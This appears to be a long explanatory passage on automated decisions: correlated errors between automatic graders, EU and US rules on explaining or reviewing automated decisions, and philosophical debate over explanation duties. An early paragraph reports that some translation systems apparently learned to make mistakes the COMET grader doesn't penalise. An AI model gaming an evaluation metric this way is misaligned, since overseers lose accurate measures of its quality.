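### When models grade other models

A company that can't afford enough human raters may add a second automatic grader. How much this helps depends on whether the two graders make the same mistakes. In the travel site example, the first grader missed 20,000 of 50,000 serious errors. Suppose a second grader also misses 40% of all serious errors, and the site holds back anything that either grader rejects.

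| How the second grader's mistakes relate to the first's | Share of the remaining 20,000 errors it misses | Serious errors published |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 8,000 |
| Strongly correlated | 80% | 16,000 |
| Identical | 100% | 20,000 |

The second grader is equally accurate in every row, but it removes 12,000 errors if its mistakes are independent of the first grader's and none if they are identical. A company that tested each grader separately would see no difference between the three cases.

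Measurements from the 2025 contest provide evidence of this kind of overlap. COMET agreed better with people once the organisers had removed translation systems that might have been trained to score well with automatic graders, apparently because those systems had learned to make mistakes that COMET didn't penalise. LASER has a related bias towards machine translations over professional human ones. Neither result shows how much any two graders overlap today, and the organisers could not be sure how each system had been trained.

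Graders from different companies can share mistakes too, since many models are trained on much of the same web text. If "esquisito" is often confused with "exquisite" in that text, switching to another company's grader may not help. Asking the same model twice is worse, because a consistent model will mostly repeat its first answer.

The travel site could measure the overlap directly. If people read 10,000 of the reviews that the first grader approved, they should find about 222 serious errors in 83 hours. The site could then run the second grader on those 222. If it also misses 178 of them (80%), the site would do better to spend its money on human reviewers for the weakest languages.

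## Which automated decisions must by law be explained or reviewed?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly limited the duty to explain or review automated decisions to those that can deprive a person of something important, such as a loan, a job or a social media account. No general law in either place requires anyone to explain or review each ranked post, translated hotel review or left turn by a driverless car. Lawmakers regulate feeds and cars mainly as whole systems, and they hardly regulate most translation. The most detailed rules are European. The woman in Phoenix has few of these rights at home, but some would apply if she opened her video app at the hotel in Lisbon.

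| Rule | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions by software alone | An account of the logic, and usually human intervention | The person affected | On request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | A design that people can oversee | Organisations that use the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
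| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision | The person affected | On request, in practice from December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | The main ranking parameters | All users | At all times |
| Same act, Article 38 | The largest platforms | A feed that doesn't use profiling | All users | At all times |
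| Same act, Article 17 | Services that store users' content | A statement of reasons | The user whose content they restrict | When the restriction begins |
| Same act, Article 20 | Online platforms, except small ones | A complaint decision not made by software alone | The user who complains | For at least six months after the restriction |
| US health rule, 45 CFR 92.201 | Health providers and insurers with federal funding | Human review of critical machine translations | Patients with limited English | Before use |
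| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies behind self-driving cars | Evidence of safety and information about incidents | The government | Before approval and during use |
| UN Regulation 157 | Carmakers | Safety evidence and a recorder in each car | The approval authority | Before sale |
| California's 2026 rules | Driverless car companies | Quick answers to emergency workers and reports of traffic violations | Emergency workers and the state | Within 30 seconds and 72 hours |

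### The European threshold

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

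The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

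The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The law therefore covers some of what the EDPS calls quasi-automation. But the Court didn't say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that lends to a third of applicants with poor scores, after looking at their payslips, could argue much more convincingly that its staff make the decisions.

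### What counts as an explanation

The second ruling concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, an Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR requires. A different Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet should have told her.

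In February 2025 the Court ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary, notes that a company must describe the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm. In the Court's view, a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't use it. It suggested that a company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

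That is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the operator would have accepted the customer if she had lived at her address for two more years, or if she had paid one old bill on time. Both explanations would be true, but only the second would help her notice that the bill belonged to a previous tenant. A company that wanted to avoid a dispute could give her the first.

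The Court's ruling on trade secrets may help here. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides in private how much the customer may see. An official with access to the information is better placed than the customer to notice that the company left out the old bill. Such a review costs far more than a standard letter, so it can only work for a small share of decisions.

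### Why feeds and translations fall below it

A video app's ranking meets the first half of the test, because no person approves it, but it usually fails the second. Being shown a clip about knife sharpening has no legal effect on the viewer and does not affect her life nearly as much as being refused a loan would.

European data protection authorities consider most targeted advertising, such as an ad for a shoe shop, unlikely to affect people significantly enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Their guidance makes an exception for people in a vulnerable position. If a company knows that someone is in financial difficulty and keeps showing them ads for high-interest loans, the effect could be significant.

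Article 22 is also poorly suited to feeds because it applies to individual decisions. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about seven weeks of ranked posts shifted some political opinions, but placing one post above another could not plausibly have done so on its own. A lawyer who examined each placement separately might find that none had a significant effect.

A platform's action against a particular user can meet the legal threshold for explanation or review. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had broken both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act in a case brought by Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X had made his account harder to find without telling him why. The restriction mattered more to him than to a casual user because he used the account for his work.

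Translation usually falls outside Article 22 for the more basic reason that the software doesn't decide anything about a person. Even when Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated caption, officers made the decision. A European lawyer might cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that such officers "draw strongly" on the translation. But a credit score assesses a person, while a translation is only supposed to repeat what someone wrote. European police work also has a separate data protection law.

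### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposed Article 22 would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The difference affects who has to make the case, because under a prohibition a company must show that an exception applies, and doubtful cases are decided against automation.

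The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have largely resisted this change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council's first compromise draft had dropped the change. In April 2026, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a note from the government chairing the talks, described a text that kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions. For the contract exemption, a recital (one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law) clarified that an automated decision could count as "necessary" even if a person could have made it instead.

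That clarification would matter a great deal to the Austrian phone operator. On a strict reading, its software is never necessary, because it could hire clerks to assess every applicant by hand. The new recital would remove that objection, although a rejected applicant could still ask for a person to reconsider her case. In effect, people would review only the decisions that customers contest.

The Council of the EU's second June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), left this part of the text unchanged. The governments agreed their position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* both summarise that position, and neither lists a change to Article 22. The agreed text probably still contains the June wording, though a summary can easily leave out a recital.

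None of this is law yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law, talks on the final text can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. EU leaders called in March for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which now leaves very little time. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the existing Article 22 and both court rulings apply.

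### The AI Act covers some decisions people make

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, which the act calls automation bias. This may be hard to achieve through design alone, since urging people to pay attention had little effect in Mackworth's experiments.

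Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the system to have acted alone. If a bank clerk properly considers an AI system's credit assessment and refuses a loan, the applicant has no claim under Article 22 against the clerk's decision, but she could still ask for an explanation under Article 86.

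In June 2026 the EU adopted another part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI shortly before most of them were due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* found these dates in both institutions' negotiating positions that spring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to be of much use before December 2027.

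Even then, the AI Act will have little effect on feeds, translations and cars:

- The high-risk list doesn't include recommendation engines in general. It does cover software that targets job advertisements or filters applicants, and systems meant to influence how people vote.
- Translation isn't on the list either. A recital gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can stay outside the high-risk rules, even in a sensitive area.
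- Cars come under the EU's separate vehicle approval laws. The AI Act leaves it to the Commission to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The treatment of translation is the most questionable. If an asylum seeker writes that he was "threatened by the police" and the software translates this as "threatened the police", the official assessing his claim will be working from a false statement, even if she carefully oversees every other AI system used in the case. Classifying translation as preparatory makes sense only if someone checks the important sentences before the official relies on them.

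### What platforms owe their users

The Digital Services Act regulates feeds more directly. A platform must state in its terms which parameters matter most in its recommendations and why, and tell users how they can change them. The platform has to explain how the system works in general, but not why it ranked a particular clip first for a particular user. Ads require slightly more explanation, because each one must come with information about the main parameters used to choose its audience.

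Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation engine that doesn't use profiling. That version could show clips in chronological order or show everyone in Portugal the same popular ones, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on inferences about each person.

The option to leave a profiled feed is less useful if the choice doesn't last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep the feed users chose. Meta said it would appeal.

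The rules are much stricter when a platform restricts a user's post. If it removes the post, lowers its visibility or suspends the user's account for breaking the law or the platform's terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, and the ways to appeal. It must also disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision. Platforms don't have to send a statement for bulk commercial spam.

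The user can then complain to the platform free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. The platform may use software to help but can't leave the decision to it. Users have none of these rights over ordinary ranking. An author whose post appears below another because the model predicted fewer replies gets no statement, but she should get one if a moderation filter pushed her post down the feed for breaking a rule. Both look the same to her, so she depends on the platform to tell her which happened.

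### Explaining three and a half million decisions a day

Statements of reasons are the largest test so far of whether companies can explain large numbers of individual automated decisions. Online platforms, except small ones, must send a copy of each statement, with personal data removed, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

*The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covers the database's first 100 days, when the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed 353 million statements, or about 3.5 million a day. Reading them as they arrived, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 1,200 people working full time. The platforms could file so many because a statement is mostly a form, with fields for the type of content, the restriction and the rule. Software can fill in the form as it removes the post.

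In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied 156 million statements from two months and found that platforms used automation to detect and decide on most of the rule-breaking content. X was the exception and reported using no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The two platforms' rules differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

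The quality of the statements was poor. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that one of the most common reasons given was that content fell outside the "scope" of the platform's service, which tells an author almost nothing about what she did wrong. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024), based on 131 million statements from November 2023, partly blames the database's structure, which lets platforms choose how much to reveal.

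All three studies cover the first few months, when the platforms were still new to the system, so reporting may have improved since. The database also lacks the posts themselves, which is harder to fix. A researcher who reads that a platform removed a video for hate speech can't judge whether the removal was right. The person who posted the video knows what was in it, so even a short statement may be enough for her to check the decision, much as the highlighted path let people check a maze.

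Her complaint also directs reviewers to the cases most likely to need human attention. If authors contested 1% of the 3.5 million decisions a day and each complaint took ten minutes to review, the platforms would need about 740 reviewers in total, compared with about 74,000 to spend ten minutes on every decision. This reduction depends on authors recognising mistakes and complaining about them, and a vague statement makes both less likely.

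The statements have so far been more useful to outsiders in bulk than individually. Millions of them together showed that X claimed to use no automation, which no single statement could have shown, and researchers could then compare that claim with what X had published elsewhere about its automated tools.

### A human check for critical translations

The clearest legal duty to have a person review machine translation comes from American health care. The rule, 45 CFR 92.201, applies to hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive money from the federal health department. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

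- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language

If translation software leaves the word "once" untranslated in a leaflet that tells a patient to take a tablet "once a day", a Spanish speaker could read it as "eleven", which is what "once" means in Spanish. A translator would notice the error in seconds, but the patient may have no reason to doubt the leaflet.

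The rule requires a person to review the translation before it is used, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works. A clinic can publish machine-translated parking directions unchecked but has to pay someone to check its translated consent forms. Even a high quality-estimation score doesn't exempt a consent form, because the duty depends on what the text is for. Clinics decide which texts are critical, though, and one that wants to save money could classify too few texts that way.

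The rule took effect in July 2024 and is still law. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older order on services for people with limited English, but an executive order can't repeal a regulation. That October a federal court in Mississippi struck down the gender identity provisions in the same set of rules but left the translation requirement in place.

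Europe has a looser duty in criminal cases. A 2010 directive entitles suspects who don't understand the language to written translations of essential documents, such as the charges and the judgment, and lets them complain if the quality is too low for a fair trial. It doesn't require a human translator, and it covers only documents the suspect receives, so it wouldn't stop police from misreading a caption he had written. When the woman in Phoenix books the hotel in Lisbon, only ordinary consumer law protects her.

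### Permission to drive

Driving laws mostly address the demand for explanation by requiring evidence and records. They give a passenger in a driverless taxi no right to learn why the car waited for a gap in traffic, but the company must convince an authority that the car drives safely, usually before it can carry passengers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each approved vehicle drives, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false safety information.

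Under the act, a person in the driver's seat also can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while an approved system is in control, though she may have to take over when the system signals. Government inspectors can investigate what caused an incident without assigning fault. Britain planned to start small trials of driverless taxis in spring 2026 and to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

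United Nations rules cover cars sold in many countries, including Britain and the EU members. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, allows a car to drive itself in a motorway lane under set conditions. If the driver has to take over, the car must warn her and normally give her at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. Drivers took about 3 seconds on average to take over in the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, so ten seconds allows for slower drivers.

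Each car must also carry a recorder that stores when the system was switched on, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver did so. The record shows whether the driver or the system was driving at the time of a crash, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to brake. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation. It covers cars without a driver and relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports on how the cars perform in use.

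The United States doesn't apply the UN rules, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's rules of April 2026, which put a 2024 state law into practice, focus on cars that get in the way. A company must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. If officials mark out an emergency zone electronically, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The rules also let the state restrict a fleet's roads, speed or size without withdrawing the company's permit.

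Police in California long had trouble ticketing driverless cars. Since July 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The department may not learn much from a single notice about an illegal left turn, but it has good reason to ask for the company's records if it receives twenty about the same turn at the same junction.

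## Does requiring explanations defeat the purpose of automation?

Lawmakers have not made companies explain every ranked post, translated review or left turn, and one argument holds that they never should. It has two premises:

- People automate a decision so that they can stop paying attention to it.
- An explanation does nothing unless somebody pays attention to it.

If both are true, requiring explanations uses up the attention that automation freed. A translated hotel review would save the woman in Phoenix very little effort if she also had to read a paragraph about how the software chose each word.

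Requiring explanations would defeat the purpose of automation if somebody had to read an explanation of every decision. That conclusion doesn't follow if a company has to explain a decision only when someone questions it, or explain its whole system once.

Explanations may also be for someone other than the person whose attention automation saves. When a bank uses software to assess loans, it saves its clerks' time, but an applicant it refuses may gladly spend an hour finding out why. Automation also has purposes besides saving attention. The feed on X, for example, is a new product, because nobody ever sorted thousands of posts by hand for each person who opened the site.

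### Which decisions can go unexplained?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) see no need for a system to explain its decisions if wrong results have no significant consequences, or if engineers have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so well that people trust it despite its flaws. Their examples are programs that choose ads, sort mail by postal code and keep aircraft from colliding. The exemption isn't only for trivial matters, since a mistake in the aircraft program could kill everyone on board.

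"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanations are needed when the description of the problem is incomplete, meaning that people want something from the system that nobody has managed to turn into a target or a test. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty. If a car can locate a cyclist only to within 20 centimetres, its software can allow for that margin. But if the engineers never thought about cyclists carrying ladders, they have no margin to build into the software.

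Driving is incomplete in this sense, because nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail. Later reviews extended the exemption to recommendations of music (*Explain To Decide*, 2023) and films (*Interpretability and Explainability*, 2020), which is sensible for a single song or film. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also call a problem incomplete if the system optimizes a stand-in for what people want, and engagement is a stand-in. Twitter's ranking chose political tweets that users wanted to see less than those in the chronological feed. By this test, a social feed needs explaining even if no single post matters. Ad servers, their own example of a system that needs no explanation, are a doubtful case for the same reason, because a program that predicts purchases well may still pick out people who can't afford to buy.

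The philosopher Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the duty to explain should depend on the decision, not the technology used to make it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and he would not demand that children in general be "explicable". Similarly, a bank should have to explain why it refused a loan, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision.

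One of Robbins's examples of a decision that needs no explanation is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would once have caught. Such over-reliance would be a harm, but the way to detect it is to compare how many cases operators catch with and without the software. Reasons for each alert would not help with that.

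Robbins also argues that to use a machine learning system's explanation, someone has to know which reasons are acceptable. A bank that already knows the acceptable reasons could write them into an ordinary program, so it wouldn't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

This goes too far, because people can recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to list. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model, studied by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted complications from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the hospital records, but only because these patients watched their breathing, came in early and got treatment faster. A hospital that used the model to decide who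 could wait might have delayed the care that was keeping them alive. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see the problem once the rule was visible.

Knowing which reasons are acceptable also isn't enough to make a decision. A bank may know that it's fair to consider income and debt but not how much weight to give each, and a model can learn those weights from past loans.

### Judging the aim instead of the decision

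Harvard researcher David Weinberger raised a different objection to explanations in *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018), arguing that developers shouldn't sacrifice a system's intelligence to make it understandable. According to Quartz, he thinks people can only follow models with few variables, while machine learning is useful because it can handle many more. He wants society to decide what each system should optimise, such as whether a driverless car should put speed or safety first. People can decide this without knowing how a neural network works, and a single choice can apply to all of a system's decisions.

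In a 2020 paper summarised in Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether people need interpretability at all. She argues that people usually want it as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination, and that other methods may achieve that goal. The case of the Palestinian man whom police arrested over a mistranslated "good morning" illustrates her point. He needed an officer who could read Arabic, and an explanation of how the translation model worked would have been useless to him.

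However, choosing a good aim doesn't guarantee that a system achieves it. Waymo could truthfully say that it designs its cars for safety, but its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do. They found that the same criticisms applied to every application they examined, and that developers couldn't easily avoid them by redesigning the system. They argue that developers should have to prove that using such a system isn't harmful. Under that rule, a company couldn't defend a hiring program just by saying that it aims to find good workers.

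Selbst and Barocas also want to look beyond single decisions, but they would have developers justify the model's rules. They separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if it is too complicated to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow its rule but can't see why the rule should hold. Suppose a lender's model charges more to people who apply after midnight. The rule is clear, but an applicant can't tell whether late applications predict missed payments or just reflect who works night shifts.

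Intuition works well for rules that are obviously right or wrong, like the one about asthma, and badly for the strange but real patterns that make machine learning valuable. To judge the midnight rule, an outsider would need to know what data the lender used, what else it tried and why it chose this model. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document these choices. Documentation takes time to write and read, but the lender needs to document each version of the model only once.

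Explanations of a model's inner workings could be used in the same way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that such explanations could help predict failures and expose faulty mechanisms that test scores miss. If engineers found that a translation model was treating "esquisito" as a Spanish word, they could expect the same mistake in thousands of hotel reviews. But Lee and colleagues say this will work only if explanations contain claims that other researchers can test and reproduce, which many current methods can't yet guarantee.

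### How much attention would explanations take?

The attention that explanations take each day depends on three numbers:

daily attention = N × d × t

N is the number of decisions a day, d is the share that people question, and t is the time they spend on each explanation. The table assumes N is one billion and t is 60 seconds.

| Share of decisions questioned | Explanations a day | Hours of attention a day |
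|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000,000 | 16.7 million |
| One in 100 | 10,000,000 | 167,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,670 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 16.7 |

The argument against explanations is convincing for the top row but not for the bottom row, where three people could read all the explanations in a working day and the service would still make 999,999,000 decisions without anyone having to think about them.

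Sixty seconds is enough to read a short reason but not to investigate a dispute. If each of the 1,000 questions in the bottom row took ten hours to answer, the company would need 1,250 full-time staff. It could save much of this time if many questions had the same cause. If 400 people asked about the same mistranslated word, one investigation could answer all of them.

Explaining decisions on request requires preparation. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system keeps no information about a decision unless its designers make it do so. If each record takes up two kilobytes, a billion decisions a day produce two terabytes of records. A large company can afford to store that much, and nobody has to read a record until someone asks about the decision. But keeping the records creates a privacy risk, since they show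 what each person watched or where they travelled.

The same group suggests that a regulator could require a system to be explainable in a certain share of cases or in certain situations. A developer could then use more complicated logic for the few cases that need it. For example, a bank might have to be able to explain every refusal but not every approval. This would suit applicants, since few people ask why their loan was approved.

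### The mistakes nobody asks about

A low number of questions can mean that a system works well or that people can't see its mistakes. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a day and a million of them (one in 1,000) are harmful. If 1% of the people affected notice and ask, the company gets 10,000 questions a day. If only one in 100,000 does, it gets ten. The harm is the same in both cases, but in the second the company looks a thousand times better and spends almost nothing on explanations.

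Robbins raises this problem himself when he asks how someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would know that anything harmful had happened. She at least knows about the refusal, whereas the reader of a fluent mistranslation doesn't know about the error. A user whose feed leaves out most local news would not know to ask for an explanation without comparing it with other people's feeds or an unranked version.

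Some harms are also too small to be worth asking about, even when people notice them. Suppose each of the billion decisions wastes half a second of a user's time on a post she would rather not have seen. Nobody would spend 60 seconds reading an explanation to recover half a second, but together the half-seconds add up to about 139,000 hours a day. Fifty people studying the ranking system for five weeks would use 10,000 hours. If their work removed a tenth of the waste, it would save users more than that every day.

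These numbers are invented, but they show how leaving explanations to individual choice can go wrong, because each person is right not to ask and everyone is worse off as a result. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) makes a similar point about power. A platform's decision to promote or demote one person's post may matter little, he argues, but its decisions about all posts can have a decisive effect on public debate. The experiment in which about seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted some political opinions is consistent with this, though it can't show how large the effect would be on a whole country.

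Statistics can reveal harms that no individual notices, and they can also justify demanding an explanation. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe, a person who alleges discrimination in the United States usually has to present evidence that it was intentional before the other side must explain itself. But in areas such as employment, housing and jury selection, it can be enough to show that the results disproportionately exclude people of one race or sex. Similarly, if an audit found that a platform showed teenagers far more posts about extreme dieting than it showed adults, a regulator could require the platform to explain why, even if no teenager had complained.

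### Who should get the explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), defends an individual right to explanations based on people's need to plan and to contest decisions. Someone who knows what a lender looks for can decide which debt to pay off before she applies. If the lender still refuses her, she can point out a mistake. This is a strong argument for explaining decisions about loans and jobs. It also applies to an author who earns her living from posts on X and needs to know why her audience has disappeared. It is weaker for a viewer who wonders why a clip about knife sharpening was ranked first, because she has little to plan and nothing to gain by contesting the ranking.

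Selbst and Barocas warn that explanations designed to help people get a better result can shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people affected. If a lender charges more for applications made after midnight, telling night-shift workers to apply earlier may get them cheaper loans, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair.

Lazar calls Vredenburgh's justification excellent and sees his own argument as a complement to it. He is concerned with people who use software to govern, which he defines as deciding, carrying out and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. He thinks social media companies do this when they police what users say and determine what they read. He argues that people with such power owe the community as a whole an explanation that lets its reasonably competent members work out whether those in charge are using their power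 properly and have a right to it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what this would require. A company would have to disclose its decision rules and show that its training data are suitable, that its process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. It wouldn't have to explain each person's feed to them. Researchers, journalists and regulators could do most of the reading, so the attention required would not grow with the number of decisions. X's published weights meet part of this demand, but they don't show why its model predicts that a particular viewer will reply.

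An explanation also can't give a company the right to govern. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar argues that this right has to come from the community through democratic procedures. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) likewise objects that users never authorised platforms to govern them and can't meaningfully shape how they do it. If that is right, the objection would remain even if X published everything about its ranking. The argument is much less persuasive for a travel site that translates hotel reviews, because the site doesn't govern anyone by translating them.

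### Do critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who demand full transparency from algorithms often apply a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. When a judge gives reasons for a sentence, nobody asks for a description of her brain activity, and her reasons may leave out influences she isn't aware of. On this view, automated decisions should have to come with the kind of reasons people give, not a complete account of the software's calculations.

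In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that are incomplete and sometimes unrealistic but that people can understand. He is right that most people couldn't use a complete account, but a simplified one is trustworthy only if someone can test it against what the system does.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a person. This would stop companies from avoiding their duties by handing decisions to software, without adding duties that no person has. The group worried that a company might give up on a smart toaster if it had to explain why the toaster stopped when it did.

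American law doesn't hold people to a single standard of explanation either. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can force a jury to explain why it believed a witness. A government agency must publicly explain a new policy, and courts then usually assume that its individual decisions are correct unless there is evidence against them. The agency arrangement would suit a social network. X would have to explain why it reduced the weight of a reply in its ranking, but it would have to defend the order of two posts only if someone had evidence of a mistake.

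In some cases, there are also good reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people. Lazar discusses COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it could tell engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no single judge could do.

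Machines are also easier to test. An investigator can give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's sex, but a judge would remember the first hearing. It is therefore reasonable to ask a company to run that test a thousand times, even though no one could ask the same of a judge.

### Accuracy, secrecy and gaming

Requiring explanations can have drawbacks besides the attention they take. Weinberger's main worry is accuracy. Suppose a requirement leads a company to replace an opaque model that is wrong 1% of the time with a simpler one that is wrong 1.1% of the time. At a billion decisions a day, the simpler model would make a million more mistakes daily. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that even if the model stays the same, people may reject its best answer and choose one that is easier to defend.

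The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that this trade-off always exists. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she notes that an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second model, like LIME's formula, that reproduces most but not all of the original's behaviour. For high-stakes decisions, she would therefore use a model that people can understand directly.

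She thinks this is possible because of what she calls the Rashomon set, the group of models that are all reasonably accurate on the same data. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), a blog post about her paper, explains that if this group is large, it often contains at least one model that people can follow. A bank can check this by building a simple model and comparing it with the opaque one. If both predict missed payments equally well, the bank can use the simple model without losing accuracy.

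Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like loans, which depend on a manageable list of facts such as income and debt. It is much weaker for translation, because older systems built from rules that people could read translated far worse than today's neural networks. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, doubts that people can expect an explanation for every prediction the largest models make. A travel site that wants fewer serious translation errors would do better to pay for more human checks than to wait for a readable model.

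Companies also object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and colleagues answer that an investigator can often learn what she needs without seeing inside the system, by changing one fact about an applicant and running the system again. A competitor might use millions of such tests to copy the system, so a company could reasonably limit the number of tests or let only approved investigators run them.

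The same group worries more about the work of building explanations into a system, which is harder for small companies to afford. A strict rule could therefore protect large companies from competition. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting small companies, as the EU did for several duties in the Digital Services Act, but a small lender can refuse a loan just as unfairly as a large one.

Gaming is a problem when people can satisfy a rule without doing what the rule is supposed to reward. If a bank reveals that it looks at debt, applicants may pay off their credit cards, which makes them safer borrowers. If X reveals that it rewards posts likely to get replies, some authors will write posts that start arguments. The problem is partly the rule itself, because a reply is a poor sign that a post was worth reading. Authors could also discover by trial and error that arguments bring a larger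 audience, so keeping the rule secret would only slow them down.

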